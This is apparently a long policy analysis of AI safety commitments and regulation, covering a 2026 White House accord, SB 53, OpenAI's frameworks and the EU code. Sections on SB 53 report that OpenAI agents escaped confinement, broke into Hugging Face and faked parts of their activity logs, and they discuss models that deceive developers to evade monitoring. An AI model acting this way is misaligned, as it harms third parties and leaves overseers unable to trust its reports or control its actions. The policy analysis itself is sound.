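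Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US government, as deputy director of the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. He finds the word "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards. His reading is slightly too harsh, since the accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to" the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them, but he is right that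 a lawyer would struggle to prove a breach.

The accord might still gain some legal force indirectly. California is suing OpenAI under consumer law for allegedly giving the public false assurances about its testing, and a state could try a similar suit against a company that announced an independent audit and never had one. Vague promises are hard to sue over, so companies become easier to sue as they make more specific claims about what they have done.

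### The December dates

On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that the pledges are still voluntary.

| Deadline | Commitment | What a company could still lack on that date |
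| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Any power for the team to halt a test |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A finished audit, or a date for one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | An outside opinion on whether the standards are high enough |
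| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The meeting |

The last row follows the White House's wording. In the statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, but they "committed to having in place" the control standards by the deadline. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards. An auditor that starts promptly may therefore have little to audit against, or may help write the standards it will later apply.

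These dates improve on the September text because outsiders can check some of them. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. OpenAI is ahead on the board committee because its Safety and Security Committee already exists. That committee can delay releases, a power the accord does not mention.

### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

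Two earlier sets of voluntary promises give some idea of what to expect. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to pay people who report flaws, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Much of this was meant to benefit outsiders, whereas the 2026 accord does not require the companies to publish anything.

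Days after the first signing, Morar and Trivedi (2023) welcomed the commitments in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* but objected that they had no timelines, no means of enforcement and hardly any role for civil society. The 2026 accord's December dates supply timelines, but the accord is no stronger on enforcement than its predecessor, and its four layers give civil society no role.

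Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

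The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Of the other companies that signed the 2026 accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, while xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments.

Companies did best where a promise required little of them or helped sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do. They averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound, but companies that make no such models passed automatically, and the eight that do averaged 84%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with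 the government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish proof of most of what they did, and they have good reason to keep the security of their model weights confidential. Some of the low scorers barely develop models. The scores also can't show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments. The same may be true in 2026, since the Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously committed to them.

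If the 2023 pattern holds, companies will mostly meet the accord's visible duties, such as hiring an auditor, which is easy to arrange and good publicity. Outsiders will find it much harder to see whether a company delays a profitable model because of a bad audit, and that is the promise companies are most likely to break.

### The Seoul pledge to stop

The second set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more ambitious in one respect. Twenty companies, including several Chinese ones, agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The 2026 accord has no comparable substantive rule. The Seoul pledge has a large gap, however, because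 each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three of the Chinese companies that the same paper names as signatories. The other 12 had, consistent with the count of "at least 12" companies with a published or announced framework in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). More than half of those frameworks dated from 2025. The pledge probably helped, although legislators were also starting to include frameworks in reporting requirements, which gave companies another reason to write one.

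The frameworks are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and gave low scores. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. More seriously, they found that the wording makes it difficult to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A pledge to stop at a threshold has little value if outsiders can't tell when the company has reached it.

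An outside audit might help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews. The accord extends outside review to six large companies, but its auditors check whether controls work as intended, and a company could pass that check while ignoring a threshold.

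### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Supporters can point out that the accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while bills on frontier AI were still in Congress. It also covers most of the leading American developers, including rivals who disagree publicly about safety. California's SB 813, by comparison, requires nothing of developers. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

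National Law Review makes the best case for taking the accord seriously. Banks and public companies already combine management controls, internal and independent testing, and board oversight, and a law that required the same of AI developers might stay useful for longer than one that prescribed technical safeguards. The accord also changes the administration's position. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump has now publicly endorsed external auditors, which will make it harder for him to oppose a bill that requires them.

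The critics object above all to self-policing. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump argued the companies would be "policing each other", because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. Martin replies in effect that the accord doesn't change companies' financial incentives. Developers will move money, staff and computing power from capability to safety only when a safety failure would hurt them more than falling behind. Anthropic, the signatory keenest on slowing down, made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to its leaked filing, so even a sincere company is under pressure to keep selling better models. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports other complaints, including that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and doesn't mention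 the slowdown that Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier.

Other critics worry that the accord will displace law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, paraphrased its first point as "We agree not to be regulated." Some evidence supports this. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Trump said on the day of the signing that the government would not limit the development of AI or back calls for guardrails, and that Johnson had favoured voluntary commitments while other members of Congress introduced mandatory bills. Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

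The accord cannot legally displace any law, though, and California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the signing. Whether Washington could override the states by other means is a separate dispute. The risk is political, since a legislator who dislikes regulation can now say that the industry is already handling the matter. The history is mixed. Biden's 2023 commitments did not prevent an executive order with binding reporting duties, which followed three months later. Trump then repealed the order. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, but Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

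### Agreements among competitors

The companies' promise in the accord to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" raises an antitrust problem. American law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements to produce less or to release new products later. If a country's only two carmakers agreed to delay their next models by a year, buyers would be stuck with older cars and neither company would fear losing customers to the other. An agreement among AI developers to pause training would affect people who pay for chatbots in much the same way.

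Good motives are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' professional society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that the society could not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement by saying that racing makes AI dangerous.

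On 18 September 2026, before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported that month. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown. Altman had written on X that he agreed with Amodei's essay, and Musk had posted "Dario is right". Public agreement with a rival's opinion is normally not a contract or a conspiracy, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a joint decision. Martin mentions reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already holding talks on safety, which would probably interest the plaintiffs.

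Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies can cooperate on safety. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because the need for a waiver depends on what the companies want to agree on. They can share methods for detecting an escaped agent, or each promise to hire an auditor, and remain free to compete, but a joint pause would limit competition between them. Antitrust law therefore gives competitors a reason, apart from their commercial interests, to prefer process obligations to substantive ones. Even joint standards carry some risk, since six large companies could set requirements that a small rival could not afford to meet.

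Martin thinks that Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not bring antitrust cases against the companies. That would be of limited use, because customers and state attorneys general can bring their own suits, and customers who win can recover three times their losses. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from both. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the companies may discuss. Guidance would probably be enough for meetings about audits and test methods, but a company that tried to get its rivals to stop training at the same time would take a much larger legal risk.

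## California's law that holds developers to their own safety frameworks

Companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks could ignore them without breaking any law. California changed this for the largest developers with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it.

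### What SB 53 requires

A developer's duties depend on its revenue and on how much computation it uses to train a model. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large ones need a safety framework.

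The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten topics. Four concern catastrophic risk: the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, a review of those safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the risks of in-house use, including a model evading oversight. The other six are outside assessment, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of industry standards, and how the company updates the framework.

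The duty is only to describe an approach. A company that rarely used outside assessors could comply by saying so. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

The law is also limited to extreme harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

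Once a large developer has a framework, it has several recurring duties:

- It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. The default is every three months, but the company can choose another reasonable schedule.
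- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false statements about its catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of them with the companies' names removed.

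SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each person who makes a report a monthly update, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

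The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

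Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers, which would have revenue just over $500 million. Employees can sue over retaliation, but members of the public can only complain if they suspect that a company has broken its framework.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

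Under SB 53, a developer takes on more legal risk by making a specific promise than a vague one. For example, one developer's framework might promise that an outside laboratory will test every model for biological risks before release, while a rival's promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both then release a model that nobody outside the company has tested, the first developer has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million, while the rival has complied.

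A developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework can avoid a repeat violation by deleting the promise. It must publish its reason for the change, but nobody has to accept that reason. The statute also does not require notice before a change takes effect, so a company could apparently weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general is stricter about notice, because the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain corporate changes.

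The duty to publish a justification still has some value, because journalists, customers and a company's own safety staff can compare the old and new versions of a framework, and a company that weakens a promise just before a launch will look bad. But the same pressures applied to voluntary frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the law's minimum requirement as having to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

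### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI had a detailed safety framework before SB 53 existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The same document serves as its public summary for the European Union's code of practice.

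| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, weapons (including nuclear), harmful manipulation, loss of control |
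| Model reaches the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Model is highly capable at hacking | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No equivalent requirement |
| Models used only in-house | Covers significant agents that substantially extend the frontier | Covers "some cases", for the risk of evading oversight |
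| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outsiders if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions | No provision |
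| Revision | Review at least once a year | Assessment at least every 12 months; material changes and reasons published within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. That is mostly right, but the newer framework is broader in two ways. Its threshold for harm is much lower, because OpenAI took the figures from the statute. OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while the newer framework covers harmful manipulation, with an approach that OpenAI describes as exploratory and subject to change.

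The levels for biology and hacking are almost identical in the two documents. In both, the top level for hacking is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI kept its scale for measuring danger but left out much of what it had promised to do at each level. The largest omission is the promise to halt development, because that commitment is the most likely to cost the company money.

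The coalition's criticism about outside testing is weaker. The coalition contrasts "will work with third parties" in the older document with "may" in the newer one, but the older promise had so many conditions that OpenAI could skip outside tests without clearly breaking it. The Safety Advisory Group also lost less authority than it seems, because under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership could already overrule the group or decide without it.

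OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The newer document adds that the older one is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, and so may use different definitions. This is a fair reason to keep two documents, since a company that expects to revise its tests as it learns has cause to worry about being sued over an earlier version. But the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks and that not all their reporting was adequate. It then made compliance compulsory, and OpenAI responded by keeping its most demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework, which the state probably cannot enforce.

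In August 2026 OpenAI preliminarily concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical abilities in hacking. It paused some training and testing, promised new safeguards and said it would update the Preparedness Framework, which it had last revised in April 2025. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical without having updated the document. OpenAI listed the safeguards it was using, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for model weights, so it could argue that it had specified them and that the halt was over. The coalition objects that OpenAI was improvising them. If the halt requirement were in the legal framework, a court could decide who was right.

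### What other developers changed

Anthropic did something similar before OpenAI. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Midas Project) that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. In February 2026 the company rewrote that policy, dropping its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

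Anthropic's reasons matter because it had endorsed SB 53 and had a strong reputation for safety. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors did not. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

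If Karnofsky is right, strict promises can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger them, and a legal penalty would add to the pressure. That is a real drawback, but it is also a reason to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's revised policy requires this.

Gallagher's other two cases concern companies that kept their wording but allegedly didn't follow it. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later said it had done additional evaluations. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on a new model, because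 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to coding models, although Gallagher replies that a dishonest agent may be more dangerous when it can act on its own. SB 53 was not yet in force, but outsiders could spot the discrepancy within days because xAI had published a number. Since SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, a lawyer would probably advise the next company not to publish such a threshold.

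### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI then failed to implement the misalignment safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect.

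OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and staff opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

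The text mostly supports the critics over OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework's entry on High cybersecurity models includes the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. An appendix also allows OpenAI to satisfy the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. On that reading, the requirement still applies to a model that lacks autonomy, and OpenAI has to demonstrate that lack to meet it. The practical difference may be small, but it determines who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is uncertain.

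The question is unsettled. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. By then OpenAI had designated its newer framework for SB 53. That framework omits the disputed requirement, so the same legal concern might not apply to a model released today, even if the safety concern did.

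### Why SB 53 did not reach the July intrusion

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Outside investigators examined the attack only because OpenAI gave them access, on terms that kept them from judging the company's safeguards or response.

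SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

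The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion arguably met the condition about the test, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and was not trying to elicit an escape. They were unsure about deception, since outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had hidden their actions. Investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the deception condition now looks much easier to meet.

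The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show. Arnold and Llerena argue that stealing test answers is far from causing mass injury, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. One could answer that 700 agents escaping confinement and attacking another company together is good evidence of increased risk. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it relies on Snow's judgment about a contested phrase, which he gave before the investigators had published. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

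Arnold and Llerena note that the reporting requirement is circular. Officials need details to judge whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous, but the developer must report to them only after it has concluded that both happened. Even then, the report must include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition of a reportable incident.

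SB 53 might still have applied through the framework. In its newer document, OpenAI says its models run by default in isolated environments with restricted outside connections. The state could argue that the July tests fell short of this, and OpenAI could reply that it had set up such an environment and the agents broke out of it. The attorney general instead sued under consumer and nuisance law.

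California appears to have announced no penalties under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. This could mean that companies are complying, that officials are still investigating or that the duties are too loose to break. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to harm, so the state lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose how it works. They call the law a critical first step and conclude that California must also build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough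 information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

SB 53 provides less verification than the report's title suggests, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services documents to read but no power to inspect a company or demand its records. Several contributors to the report have also moved to organizations with a stake in its findings. Tino Cuéllar, who proposed a model registry with Gillian Hadfield, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't make the findings wrong, but they show how few people know this subject well.

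### Fixed rules in the same state

California came close to a tougher law in 2024, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required the largest developers to have annual outside audits and maintain a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and exposed them to clearer liability. The audits were process obligations, while the release ban and the switch requirement were substantive rules. Newsom vetoed the bill after several of the largest developers opposed it and eight members of Congress told him the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

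Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the July intrusion because it gave the state several ways to act. He has a stake in that claim, since he wrote the bill and is running for Congress this year. Calvin makes the more modest claim that the state could already have been setting up compulsory audits.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on the same day as SB 53 and is much more concrete than it. Under the version Newsom signed in October 2025, an operator that knows a user is a minor must, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on one official's priorities.

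A parent with a clock can check whether the three-hour reminder appears. No auditor has to interpret the rule, and the company can't loosen "three hours" to "periodically". But the rule may still do little good, because a teenager can dismiss the notice and carry on, and a chatbot could give dangerous advice in the first ten minutes. The operator may also avoid the duty by not knowing the user's age, and what the operator knew is much harder to check than whether a reminder appeared.

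Some violations of SB 53 are easy to detect. Anyone can see whether a framework is online, whether it covers the ten required topics and whether a company has published a risk summary for its latest model. Proving that a company broke its framework usually requires internal records and an argument about what the company meant. The statute does not let a court reject a framework for making promises that are too weak.

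A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would let a court decide whether a model was too dangerous, but the state would have to prove the danger before the model had harmed anyone, using science that the developer understands better than anyone else. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce but would go out of date. California's lawmakers could write a three-hour rule because everyone agrees on how to measure three hours, but there is no similarly agreed way to measure a model's capacity to cause a catastrophe.

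### The 2026 additions

Both laws should make audits more credible, but if auditors check a company against its own framework, a thin framework makes the audit easy to pass. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. That may be unfair to Anthropic's motives, but the same problem arises with any company that writes its own test. Gallagher compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

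Newsom's order of 18 September covered on-site verifiers and a kill switch. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it also asked for recommendations by mid-November on independent verification of safety frameworks and on a longer list of reportable incidents that would include losses of control. Newsom had rejected some of the order's ideas when he vetoed SB 1047.

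OpenAI had already asked for part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also sought stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's own controls. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, and the change of position is welcome, though a company facing an investigation has good reason to propose the terms of its own regulation.

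The recommendations came out on 18 November and go well beyond OpenAI's request. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies. Independent testing and verification would be required throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

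A state baseline would address the rewriting problem, because companies could not lower their promises below it. The shutdown power closely resembles the "off-switch" in the registry proposal by Hadfield, who was one of the report's expert advisers. The cap on self-improvement is a substantive rule, and probably the hardest to draft. Developers already use AI for much of their research, so officials would have to define how much human input is enough and find out how much each company uses.

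The legislature would have to pass these proposals, which it could do quickly if Newsom calls a special session, an idea he raised in September. The other obstacle is federal preemption. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could undo the arrangement without California's consent.

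## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under SB 53, California lists the topics and each developer writes its own rules about them. In the European Union, the AI Act sets general duties and a code of practice describes in detail how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and civil society. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties bind every company the Act covers.

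### Binding duties and an optional code

Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of tasks. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market must document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

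The EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose AI don't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 to fill that gap. Any provider of general-purpose AI can use its chapters on transparency and copyright, while the safety and security chapter is for the few that make the most advanced models.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Fourteen months later Meta signed the White House accord, which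 no regulator enforces. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list either.

Signing mainly saves a company work. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, while a company that hasn't signed has to devise its own method and persuade the regulator that it is good enough. The protection is limited, since the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. California's SB 813 gives audits a similar status in lawsuits. The code also has some indirect legal force, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

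### The safety chapter, step by step

A signatory preparing to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software first needs a safety framework. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approving the framework.

The company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, in areas such as public health and fundamental rights. The company writes scenarios for each risk. One might describe an untrained criminal using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

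The company next sets its acceptance criteria, choosing the thresholds itself. It divides each risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and explains which tiers it will accept and why. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the danger. In this example, it might accept a model that helps a skilled hacker, provided that filters block most misuse, but reject one that can break into well-defended networks on its own.

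The company then evaluates the model with state-of-the-art tests designed to bring out its full abilities. Outside evaluators must also test it, and they may not depend on the company financially or managerially, a condition the White House accord lacks. The company can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an early search.

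If a company's assessment puts a model's risk above the limit the company has set, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. It must also protect the model from theft, including by a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

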